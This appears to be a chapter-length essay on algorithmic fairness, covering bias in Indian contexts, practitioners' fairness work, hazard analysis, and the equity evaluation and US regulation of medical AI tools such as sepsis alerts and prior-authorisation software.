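Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 people with long experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and public policy. The researchers, who worked at Google, also studied Indian policy documents, news coverage and AI systems in use. They argued that fairness methods developed in the United States assume reliable data, familiar protected groups and working means of redress, which developers cannot count on in India. Applying these methods across India is therefore an example of the portability trap.

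Around 2020, about half of India's population had no internet access, mainly women, rural people and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples. The argument depends more on who is offline than on the exact share. Interviewees described lending apps that use phone data to judge people without a credit history. Popular apps treated calling one's parents daily, having more than 58 stored contacts and playing car-racing games as signs of a good borrower. One interviewee had found women borrowing in male relatives' names because they expected the score to be biased against them. The lender's records then attribute the women's repayments to the men, so comparing repayment rates by sex would give the wrong answer.

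Fairness tests also assume that each record describes one person. In India, women often borrow phones, and the head of a household, usually a man, may answer a survey for a woman while the interviewer records the answers as hers. An auditor who calculates every metric correctly from such data could still be comparing the wrong people.

### Caste, religion and local proxies

In India, a fairness test that covers only race and sex would miss caste, a ranked social identity that people inherit. Dalits, whom the caste system treats as the lowest, make up about 17% of the population. A surname or occupation can reveal someone's caste, and spending on beef or pork can reveal their religion. Other proxies depend on place. Many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses, so a postcode may reveal less about its residents than it would in the United States. One interviewee said that a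 motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks out the richest person in a village.

Testing for these biases is also harder because researchers lack a large public dataset of Indian names like the one from the US census. Some groups do not fit the categories at all. For example, members of the Hijra community, who are intersex or transgender, may share a home, and a model designed around family households may treat them as fraudulent.

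After the Delhi police used face recognition to help arrest more than a thousand protesters in early 2020, an official statement said that the software "does not see faith". Even if that is true of the code, Muslims, Dalits and Adivasis would be overrepresented on a watchlist if the police built it from records of prisoners awaiting trial, however accurately the software matched faces. In 2015, Muslims were 14% of the population and 20% of these prisoners, while Dalits and Adivasis were 25% of the population and 34% of these prisoners.

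India also has its own established remedy, which nearly all the interviewees brought up. The constitution provides for quotas, called reservations, for Dalits, Adivasis and other disadvantaged groups. They cover 30% to 80% of places, depending on the policy. US courts have banned various quotas, so an Indian college may have to follow a rule that a US developer would remove as direct discrimination.

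### Harms that an error rate leaves out

Several interviewees described people who had nowhere to complain. A blind passenger had chosen to pay for a taxi electronically, but the driver insisted on cash and left, and the app offered no way to report it. Another interviewee said that when a central server stops someone's welfare payment, people do not know what went wrong or whom to ask. Local officials and frontline workers used to sort out such mistakes, but automation had removed them from the process. An error rate does not show whether a family got a wrongly stopped payment back, or how long it took.

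Some harms involve no wrong prediction. Two Indian cities gave sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, tracking devices with cameras and microphones. Some women avoided using the toilet while wearing one. Testing the device's accuracy would not have revealed this.

Sambasivan and colleagues mostly heard about these harms from experts speaking for others. Only 24 of the 36 interviewees lived in India, 25 were men, and all the interviews were in English, which about 10% of Indians understand. The interviews give examples of what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does. The contrast with the United States is also less sharp than Sambasivan and colleagues suggest. Most of the applicants scored by pymetrics had not stated their race, and job seekers in New York often cannot tell that software has rejected them.

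### Evidence from other countries

The Singapore experiment on anonymous CVs supports the claim that the relevant groups differ from place to place, since a test with black and white American names could not have revealed the low rankings of Malay and Indian women.

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of the people who build AI, published between 2019 and August 2025. Only nine included Asian participants. In one of those nine, US practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues interpret this as low awareness of responsible AI in China. It could also mean that the Chinese practitioners were thinking of a different kind of inequality, roughly as Sambasivan and colleagues would predict.

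Even in the United States, the people affected may not know enough to object. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 42 written responses to a federal health agency's questions about clinical algorithms. The respondents said that doctors were partly aware of possible bias and that patients were largely unaware of it. One respondent had interviewed women about a risk calculator, and most of them learned only during the interview that it used race. Other respondents said that patients of mixed race did not know how to interpret their results.

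A professional organisation raised the opposite worry, that if a risk-adjustment model leaves out race, some doctors might avoid minority patients for fear that their own results would look worse than expected. Checking the model's predictions for patients who received treatment would not reveal this harm. The agency had emailed about 170,000 professionals and organisations, but only five of the 42 responses came from individuals, so the responses mostly reflect the views of organisations with a strong interest in the subject.

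### Why developers overlook the setting

Developers who want to consider local groups may not know which ones matter. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed another 267. One technical director suggested that the important division for essay-marking software might be between native and non-native speakers. Customers told another team that its image software misidentified celebrities from certain countries. Adding photographs was harder than it sounded because nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese celebrities looked like.

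Teams often discovered problems only after release. In one engineer's words, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Relying on complaints works only if the people affected can make themselves heard, and one blind passenger could not report their driver.

Practitioners also lacked the data that fairness metrics require. Companies that make software for US schools are usually not allowed to collect each pupil's race. Some know the school's overall demographic make-up, but that is of little use if only the gifted or remedial classes use the product. One team working on hiring built a tool to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but didn't use it because it was unreliable.

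Few respondents had much support from their employers. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none at all. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some had gone undetected. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams that had received bad publicity, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most, and conditions elsewhere may have been worse.

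Deng and colleagues found that from 2023 onwards, more companies had specialist staff and regular procedures for fairness testing. But more than 120 of the 161 papers still reported that fairness work had lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 described tools or guidelines as too abstract for the product at hand. Some practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made the model look fair. Because fairness criteria conflict, someone who tries enough of them has a good chance of finding one the model passes.

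These totals count papers, not companies, and every member of the review team had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Still, later interviews support the same conclusion. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries. Fairness often came second to deadlines, model performance and unfinished features. Practitioners also complained of unclear definitions. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot test for that, and a lender has to consider income anyway. Practitioners may exaggerate their concern for fairness when talking to a fairness researcher, so they could be neglecting it more than the interviews suggest.

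Engineers' training may contribute to the problem. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from fields such as law, sociology and communication. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, while 23 of the 25 other studies treated it as dependent on history, power and structural inequality. Context was the challenge the software engineering reviews mentioned most often, yet 39 of them proposed changes to the model and only four proposed building fairness into the wider design process.

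The contrast partly results from how Valença and de Souza Santos chose the studies. Their criteria for the second group mentioned critiques of engineers' approaches, so they were likely to find disagreement. The mismatch within software engineering is more informative, because work in that one field identifies context as the main difficulty but mostly offers remedies that don't address it.

### Fairness hazard analysis

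In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) offer a method for examining an AI system's setting. They adapted it from safety engineering, where analysts look for conditions that could cause an accident before one happens. Their version covers the whole process, including steps that involve no software.

Suppose a firm advertises its engineering jobs only through its employees' social media accounts. The analysts first diagram the hiring process, including its people, tools, decisions and exchanges of information. They then list the points in the diagram where unfair treatment could arise. One hazard is that people outside the employees' social circles never see the advert.

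Next, the analysts work out each hazard's consequences and how they would spread to later decisions. They rate the impact from none, for a deliberate and justified difference in treatment, to critical, for structural unfairness that may break the law. They rate the likelihood from rare to systemic, where the problem is part of how the process works. They then combine the two ratings into a level of risk.

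| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

If the analysts rate the impact of the adverts as high and the firm always recruits this way, the risk is critical. In the last step, they propose a change for each hazard, such as requiring every vacancy to appear on two public job sites as well. They repeat the analysis when the process changes.

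Broccia and colleagues tried the method on hiring at a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a university school with about 150. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. For example, reviewers might favour candidates with familiar backgrounds, and a tired committee might rank later candidates lower. At the school, staff could use a language model to write interview questions, which might give an advantage to candidates who had prepared with the same model.

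Two analysts worked through each diagram separately, and only 13 of the 29 hazards were on both their lists. They kept the other 16 after discussion. One analyst alone would have missed several hazards, and a third analyst might well have found more.

The human resources staff corrected some of the findings. The manufacturer's director agreed that the format of a CV could influence reviewers, but she rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. At the university, the analysts had written that nobody was responsible for overseeing the process, and the manager replied that she was. Her team also mentioned informal personnel cases that the diagram had left out. Decisions in such cases may be the hardest to check because they are made outside any procedure.

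Like the Turing workbook's bias self-assessment, the method relies on what the participants happen to know. Only three staff members and no job applicants took part in the trial. The researchers, who had helped to develop the method, did not test whether their proposed changes made hiring fairer. The method produced a list that staff recognised as mostly realistic, and it took a few meetings and some expert time.

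### What the public considers fair

A deployer could also ask the public which rule is fair. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Jakesch and others compared AI practitioners, crowdworkers and a representative sample of the US population. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public and the crowdworkers tended to favour safety and privacy. Practitioners ranked fairness fairly high in two surveys and lower in two others.

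Judgments of fairness also vary between cultures. Sambasivan and colleagues cite an experiment with children in seven countries, including India, Uganda and the United States. Children in all seven came to dislike getting less than another child, but children in the West were more likely to dislike getting more. In another study, children from a partly hunter-gatherer African society shared rewards more equally than children from two other cultures and gave merit little weight.

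Dividing rewards among children is very different from setting bail, and a bank cannot learn from a ranking of values whether its customers want equal approval rates or equal error rates. Someone might favour equal selection rates for job interviews and a single risk threshold for cancer screening. To find out whether people's preferred rule changes with the decision, researchers would have to ask the same people about several decisions and explain who is harmed by each kind of mistake.

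Even a clear answer would not settle what is fair to a minority. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 Indians whether the police should use face recognition at protests, and 140 of them are Muslim, in line with their share of the population. If 80% of the others and 10% of the Muslims approve, overall approval is 70%. Reporting only the overall figure would hide that nine in ten Muslims did not approve, and they have more reason than most to fear arrest.

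Reporting each group's answers separately would show the disagreement but not resolve it. The majority may be approving a burden it will never bear, but a minority's objection is not always right either. Landlords, for example, might object to inspections for damp. A survey can establish what people fear and would accept, but constitutions and discrimination law exist partly so that some protections do not depend on those opinions.

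### Whether participation changes anything

Participatory design involves the people a system affects in designing it. Its advocates argue that those people know things the designers don't, as the blind passenger did, and that they should have a say in decisions that affect them. Valença and de Souza Santos reviewed 25 studies from law, sociology and similar fields. Eleven recommended participatory design, and seven argued that some systems, such as those for surveillance, should not exist in any form.

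Companies usually consult users late. Deng and colleagues found that user researchers or customer service staff often speak for users, after the team has settled the main features. Recruiting people from marginalised groups is difficult, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Those who do take part may not represent everyone else, and louder members can dominate a meeting. Broccia and colleagues proposed that hiring committee members write down their assessments before any discussion, which could also work for consultations.

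A more serious objection is that an organisation can listen, change a detail and cite the consultation as approval. Amsterdam's Participation Council influenced the design of the city's welfare model but could not stop the pilot.

It is unclear how often participation leads to fairer results. Only two of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review were controlled experiments, and most of the rest relied on what practitioners said. A deployer could at least publish what the participants asked for and what it changed in response, so that outsiders can judge whether the consultation made a difference.

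## Evaluating medical AI where it is used

A hospital that adopts an AI tool has to ask whether it is safe, fair, understandable to doctors and able to keep patients' data private. Guidance on medical AI lists these aims together, but they sometimes conflict. Even a tool that is equally accurate for everyone can lead to unfair care if staff respond to its alerts faster for some patients than for others. An evaluation therefore has to cover what happens after the tool produces its output.

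### Fairness among other values

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) set out six principles for AI in health: protect human autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; ensure transparency and explainability; foster responsibility and accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. The autonomy principle also covers privacy. Equity means the widest possible access to useful tools, whatever a patient's age, sex, income, ethnicity or disability. "Responsive" means people keep checking whether a tool works as intended in actual use.

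In 2024, WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. A hospital might use the same model to draft discharge letters and to answer patients' questions about chest pain, so one test before release cannot cover every use. WHO wants governments to require independent audits and impact assessments of widely used models after release. The published results should break down outcomes by type of user, for example by age, race or disability.

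In 2025 an international consortium of 117 experts published FUTURE-AI, a guideline with 30 recommended practices. Its six headings are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) list them in *RISED*, their method for testing clinical AI before use. Under fairness, it recommends that developers identify likely sources of bias, record relevant patient characteristics and test for differences between groups. It puts checking that a tool works at a particular hospital under universality, although a tool that fails there may well fail some groups more than others.

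Neither WHO nor the FUTURE-AI consortium ranks these values, but researchers give some more attention than others. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, sorted 187 papers by their main ethical theme. About a third focused mainly on transparency, and 8.6% on patient autonomy. These figures measure how often researchers write about a value and are weak evidence of how much it matters to patients.

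### Conflicts with privacy, accuracy and early access

A hospital cannot compare a tool's results for different ethnic groups unless it records ethnicity, which some patients would rather keep private. Gao and Xie (2026), in *Equity at the point of care*, suggest a compromise for emergencies in pregnancy and childbirth. Every hospital would compare results by practical factors, such as whether patients needed an interpreter or came from another hospital. Where the law allows, it would also compare results by ethnicity and disability. Only a few staff could see these data, an ethics or community body might oversee their use, and reports would leave out very small counts. Staff could not use language or insurance status to guess anyone's ethnicity.

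Leaving out small counts protects patients whom others might recognise, but it also hides what happens to the smallest groups. If a hospital suppresses any figure below ten and treats eight Roma women for severe bleeding in a year, its report will omit them. Authorised staff can still review the eight cases individually.

Fairness can also conflict with accuracy. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research in which penalising unequal results during training made models perform worse within groups, so the levelling-down objection applies to clinical tools too.

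Setting a separate threshold for each group may avoid that loss. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested this on synthetic patients, with a limit on how far accuracy could fall. Separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 test runs, whereas recalibrating the scores for each group narrowed it in only 19. The experiment does not show that real patients would benefit, and the legal objection to separate thresholds by race remains.

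A third conflict arises when a tool helps everyone, but some more than others. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, recommend that hospitals set a minimum level of performance for every group in advance and not use the tool for any group where it falls short.

A minimum standard for a medical tool can harm the patients it is meant to protect if it ignores the care they already receive. Suppose that, in each of two groups, doctors working alone recognise early 60% of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With the tool, they recognise 85% in one group and 70% in the other, but the minimum for using it in a group is 75%. Withholding the tool from the second group would mean recognising ten fewer cases early in every hundred. Using it for everyone would create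 a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups where there was none before.

The guidance offers procedures for such conflicts but no formula. The FUTURE-AI consortium asks less of a research prototype than of a tool ready for use. Saleem and colleagues favour conditional approval with repeated evaluation. They point to GRADE Evidence-to-Decision, an established framework for health decisions in which a panel considers benefits, feasibility, resources and equity together. Others can then challenge the panel's reasoning, but the panel still has to decide how much each consideration counts. Gao and Xie would restrict or switch off a tool if it caused harm or if gaps between groups widened. In the sepsis example, a widening gap could end the use of a tool that had helped both groups.

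### What emergency-department studies have measured

Saleem and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, published between January 2015 and February 2025, of AI tools that support decisions in emergency departments. They distinguished three levels of equity. Algorithmic fairness concerns whether the model performs comparably for different groups of patients. Procedural equity concerns the process around the model's use, including staff training, consent and the right to override the model. Distributive equity concerns which hospitals and populations have the tool.

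Even if a medical AI model is equally accurate for rich and poor patients, it will still widen the gap in care if only wealthy teaching hospitals can afford it. Retraining the model would not help, but public funding might.

Eighteen of the 23 studies dealt with equity in some way, but few measured it. Only one compared a model's performance by both sex and race and included estimates of uncertainty. None reported a formal fairness metric, such as a difference in error rates, and none systematically compared patients by income or insurance.

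Five studies considered procedural equity. In one, which covered 12 emergency departments, less experienced clinicians found it harder to interpret a tool for suspected heart attacks. If junior doctors cover most night shifts, patients who arrive at night might benefit less from the tool. Only four studies dealt with distributive equity, two of them indirectly. One of the four argued that rural and poorly funded departments lack the money and legal support to use AI responsibly.

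The review is a better guide to what researchers have examined than to what current tools do. Saleem and colleagues did not grade the quality of the 23 studies, none of which tested a generative language model. Five evaluated commercial products whose design the vendors had not disclosed.

### From the clinical purpose to the error rates

A useful evaluation starts with the decision the tool will influence. Roy and colleagues ask who reads the score, when, what they do next, and what harm a missed case or a false alarm would cause. For a sepsis warning, missed cases matter most. They cite research on septic shock in which each hour of delay before effective treatment was associated with a drop in survival of roughly 7.6%. Evaluators should compare missed cases across groups at a fixed alarm rate, because almost any tool misses fewer cases if it raises more alarms. For a tool that predicts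 death in intensive care, false alarms may matter more, since doctors might start end-of-life discussions with the family of a patient who would have survived.

The hospital should then find out how unequal its care already is. One example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (Dambha-Miller, Smith and Michels, 2026) cites a study of 10,789 patients in which the devices missed low oxygen in 11.7% of black patients and 3.6% of white patients. A sepsis model that uses these readings could miss more illness in black patients even if its developers had done everything else well. Comparing the model with doctors who rely on the same devices might not reveal the problem.

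The next step is to choose the groups to compare, which depend on the hospital. Grouping patients by a national list of ethnic categories may be less informative than grouping them by whether they need an interpreter or live two hours away. For emergencies in pregnancy and childbirth, Gao and Xie suggest recording the stage of pregnancy, the severity of the illness, how the woman reached the hospital, the distance, and barriers such as language or insurance. Recording stage and severity lets the hospital compare women with similar medical needs, and the other information may show which of them wait longer.

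The data need checking for the same groups. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in late 2024. People who compile a dataset should describe who is in it, who is missing and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. Those who use it should assess whether it suits their purpose and report its limits. For example, a hospital with many Bangladeshi patients may learn from the documentation that a vendor's data grouped everyone of Asian origin together. The documentation cannot supply the missing detail, so the hospital would need to run its own test.

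Comparisons of a medical AI tool's errors should use the threshold at which the hospital will run it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that shifting the threshold changed up to 49.1% of a model's decisions in one set of 99,492 diabetes records. An accuracy figure averaged over all thresholds would not show this. They also cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, published in 2021 and covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic later revised the model.

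Saleem and colleagues add that evaluators should check calibration for each group. A model may rank patients equally well within each of two groups but underestimate everyone's risk in one of them, so fewer of that group's patients will reach the risk threshold.

### From an alert to treatment in time

Equal error rates have limited value if staff respond unequally to what the software detects. In a hypothetical example, two groups of patients each include 100 people with sepsis. The software detects 80 cases in each group, but staff treat more of the detected patients in time in group A than in group B.

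| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 80 | 80 |
| Share of detected patients treated in time | 90% | 60% |
| Patients treated in time | 72 | 48 |

An audit of the software would show equal detection in both groups, yet 24 more patients got timely treatment in group A than in group B. Better software could not close this gap, because even if it detected every case in group B, staff would treat only 60 of them in time at the current response rate. Raising that rate to 90% would increase the number treated in time to 72 without changing the model. Group B might consist of patients who need an interpreter, and the delay might come from waiting for one.

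Building on this point, Gao and Xie argue that hospitals should judge equity in obstetric emergencies by avoidable delay. They apply the same method to severe bleeding after birth, dangerously high blood pressure and sepsis. The method covers simple rule-based alerts as well as machine learning, since a slow response does the same harm in either case.

The hospital records five timestamps for each patient: when the alert goes out, when a qualified clinician begins an assessment, when staff start the treatment protocol, when each critical resource is ready, and when the patient reaches definitive care. Blood, for example, counts as ready only when it is at the bedside, not when the blood bank releases it.

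A delay is avoidable if a step takes longer than a target set in advance for patients in similar condition, and neither a documented medical reason nor the patient's choice explains it. Staff record one main reason for each late step, such as a shortage, a communication failure or an administrative obstacle. If the records do not explain the delay, staff mark it as unexplained, and if unexplained delays recur, someone must act by a deadline.

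Gao and Xie illustrate this with 16 made-up alerts for severe bleeding, half for women who came directly to the hospital and half for women transferred from elsewhere. The median time from alert to blood at the bedside is 22 minutes for direct arrivals and 38 for transfers. The 90th percentile, the time within which about nine in ten patients receive blood, is 55 minutes for direct arrivals and 120 for transfers. In the example, the hospital responds by authorising blood for transferred patients in advance and changing its courier rules, then checks the figures a month later.

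A hospital that bases its targets on past performance may treat an old inequality as normal. Gao and Xie therefore propose setting two targets, for example a clinical goal of starting treatment within 30 minutes and an interim target of 45 minutes for the next three months. The hospital would also report the gap between groups in minutes, because two groups can both meet a 45-minute target even if one waits twice as long as the other.

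An effort to help one group may harm others. More sensitive alerts produce more false alarms, which can occupy operating rooms and exhaust staff. The hospital would track workload and delays in other emergencies, and adjust the alerts or return to the old settings if these got worse.

The reason codes are a weaker part of the method. Suppose a woman refuses a transfusion because nobody explained it in her language. Staff might record her refusal as the reason for the delay, which would then count as unavoidable. A reviewer would need to look at refusals among patients who needed an interpreter.

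Faster treatment also does not guarantee better health. In one study that Saleem and colleagues reviewed, an AI alarm for heart attacks cut the time from arrival to opening the blocked artery from 69 to 61 minutes, but the combined rate of deaths and serious heart problems over the following year did not improve significantly. Hospitals should therefore track deaths and complications alongside delays, as Gao and Xie recommend. Their proposal is still only a design, and they leave testing whether it improves mothers' health to future trials.

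### Monitoring after adoption

A tool can become less accurate after a hospital adopts it. One program in the emergency-medicine review, which predicted admissions from nurses' notes, fell from 83% accuracy to 74% in real use. Only three of 20 studies described any plan for updating or maintaining the model. Saleem and colleagues recommend recalculating the results for each patient group at set intervals and naming someone responsible. They also recommend tracking how often staff override the tool for each group, which could reveal that doctors trust it less for some patients.

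Automatic monitors need testing too. Roy and colleagues tested one that raised an alarm when the gap between groups seemed to change. How often it raised false alarms or missed changes depended much more on which synthetic population they used than on the disease. A hospital that copies another's alarm setting may therefore get many false alarms or miss real changes.

Monitoring only a tool's users can miss people who never reach it, like the residents who could not read the benefits kiosk. About 6% of UK households have no internet access, according to Dambha-Miller and colleagues, and the share is higher among older and poorer people. If a clinic moves its first consultation to an app, the developer may later improve the app with data from its most active users, making it even less suitable for the patients it already misses.

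A hospital may also lack the information to investigate a problem. Dambha-Miller and colleagues report that purchasing rules in Britain's National Health Service require evidence of safety, effectiveness and legal compliance, but not full disclosure of a vendor's data or training methods. They want vendors to publish results by group before a sale, but they do not test whether stricter rules lead to fairer care.

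### Small groups and the case for simpler checks

All this takes money and staff time. Much of the data Gao and Xie need is already in hospital logs, but someone has to link the records, assign reasons for delays and attend a monthly meeting. An untested tool may do the most harm in the hospitals least able to pay for this work.

A hospital may also see too few cases of a disease in a minority group to tell whether a tool works well for that group. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients from the group in a year and 20 of them have sepsis. Only those 20 can be used to estimate what share of sepsis cases the tool misses. If it detects 16, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

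Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit may mean there is no disparity, the group was too small to reveal one, or the auditors examined the wrong features. The result looks the same in each case. Their method for finding the cause of a gap was right in all 144 controlled cases, but when they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it failed without warning in all 48 cases where it should have traced the gap to the model. Auditors can at least report the smallest gap they could have detected. Hospitals can also pool several years of data, or individually examine every missed case in a small group.

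A simpler check may be enough for some tools. Anterior sells software for prior authorisation, in which US insurers decide whether to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. The software can recommend approval or pass the request to a person for review, but it never recommends refusal. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), the company's own staff compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases.

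They compared how often the software disagreed with the nurses across patient groups. They did not aim for equal approval rates, because medical guidelines properly differ by age and sex. They decided in advance that the software would pass only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between groups fell within five percentage points. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the differences by age and type of insurance were also small. These results held after adjustment for the guideline that applied to each request.

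The result for race was inconclusive. The documents included race in only 920 cases, about 13% of the total, and the researchers had to combine all non-white patients into one group. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, but the test had only about a 51% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Selvaraj and colleagues say that this result does not establish equal performance.

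The company has an interest in a favourable result, and some of its choices made that result easier to get. With errors at around 6%, a margin of five percentage points is generous. In a sample as large as the one used to compare men and women, the software could make errors in 6% of women's cases and 9.5% of men's and still pass.

The measure also combines two kinds of error. Suppose in every 1,000 requests from one group, the software sends 50 for needless review and wrongly approves 10, while in another group the numbers are reversed. Both error rates are 6%, but many more patients in the first group face a delay. Finally, the nurses' decisions were treated as correct, so any bias the software shared with them would not count as an error.

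Even so, the company used records it already had, set its margin beforehand and reported where it had too little data. That is a reasonable first check for a tool whose mistakes usually lead to another review, especially if the company reports needless reviews separately and measures how long they take. It would not be enough for an alert about severe bleeding, where most of the harm may come from what happens after the software has worked correctly.

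### The US rule on decision tools

US law requires some checking of this kind. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. Section 92.210 of the 2024 rule under the Act deals with "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The term covers both software and paper flowcharts for sorting emergency patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

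Under the rule, health providers and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk that these tools lead to discrimination. The old kidney formula would clearly be one of these tools. The score that predicted spending did not use race, so this search could have missed it, but the general ban on discrimination would still cover its use.

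The duty to identify and mitigate took effect in May 2025. At the time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* called the government's enforcement plans unclear, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was reorganising and had removed guidance from its website. In May 2026, HHS announced a restructuring of its civil rights office, which enforces the rule.

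In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but not section 92.210, the provision on decision tools. HHS confirmed in a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) that the provisions the court did not strike down remained in force.

In 2026, however, HHS issued a final rule that removed disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses the change. Section 1557 is a separate law, so the rule does not repeal the duty to examine decision tools, but it may be harder to persuade HHS to act on an unintended racial gap.

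Hospitals may also find it harder to get the figures they need. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe an earlier federal rule that required decision-support software to show clinicians its inputs, logic and performance for different groups. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that in October 2026 HHS removed 14 criteria from its health software certification programme and revised seven. The final rule was less sweeping than the proposal, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. A hospital that wants results by group would be wise to require them in its vendor contract, regardless of the certification rules.
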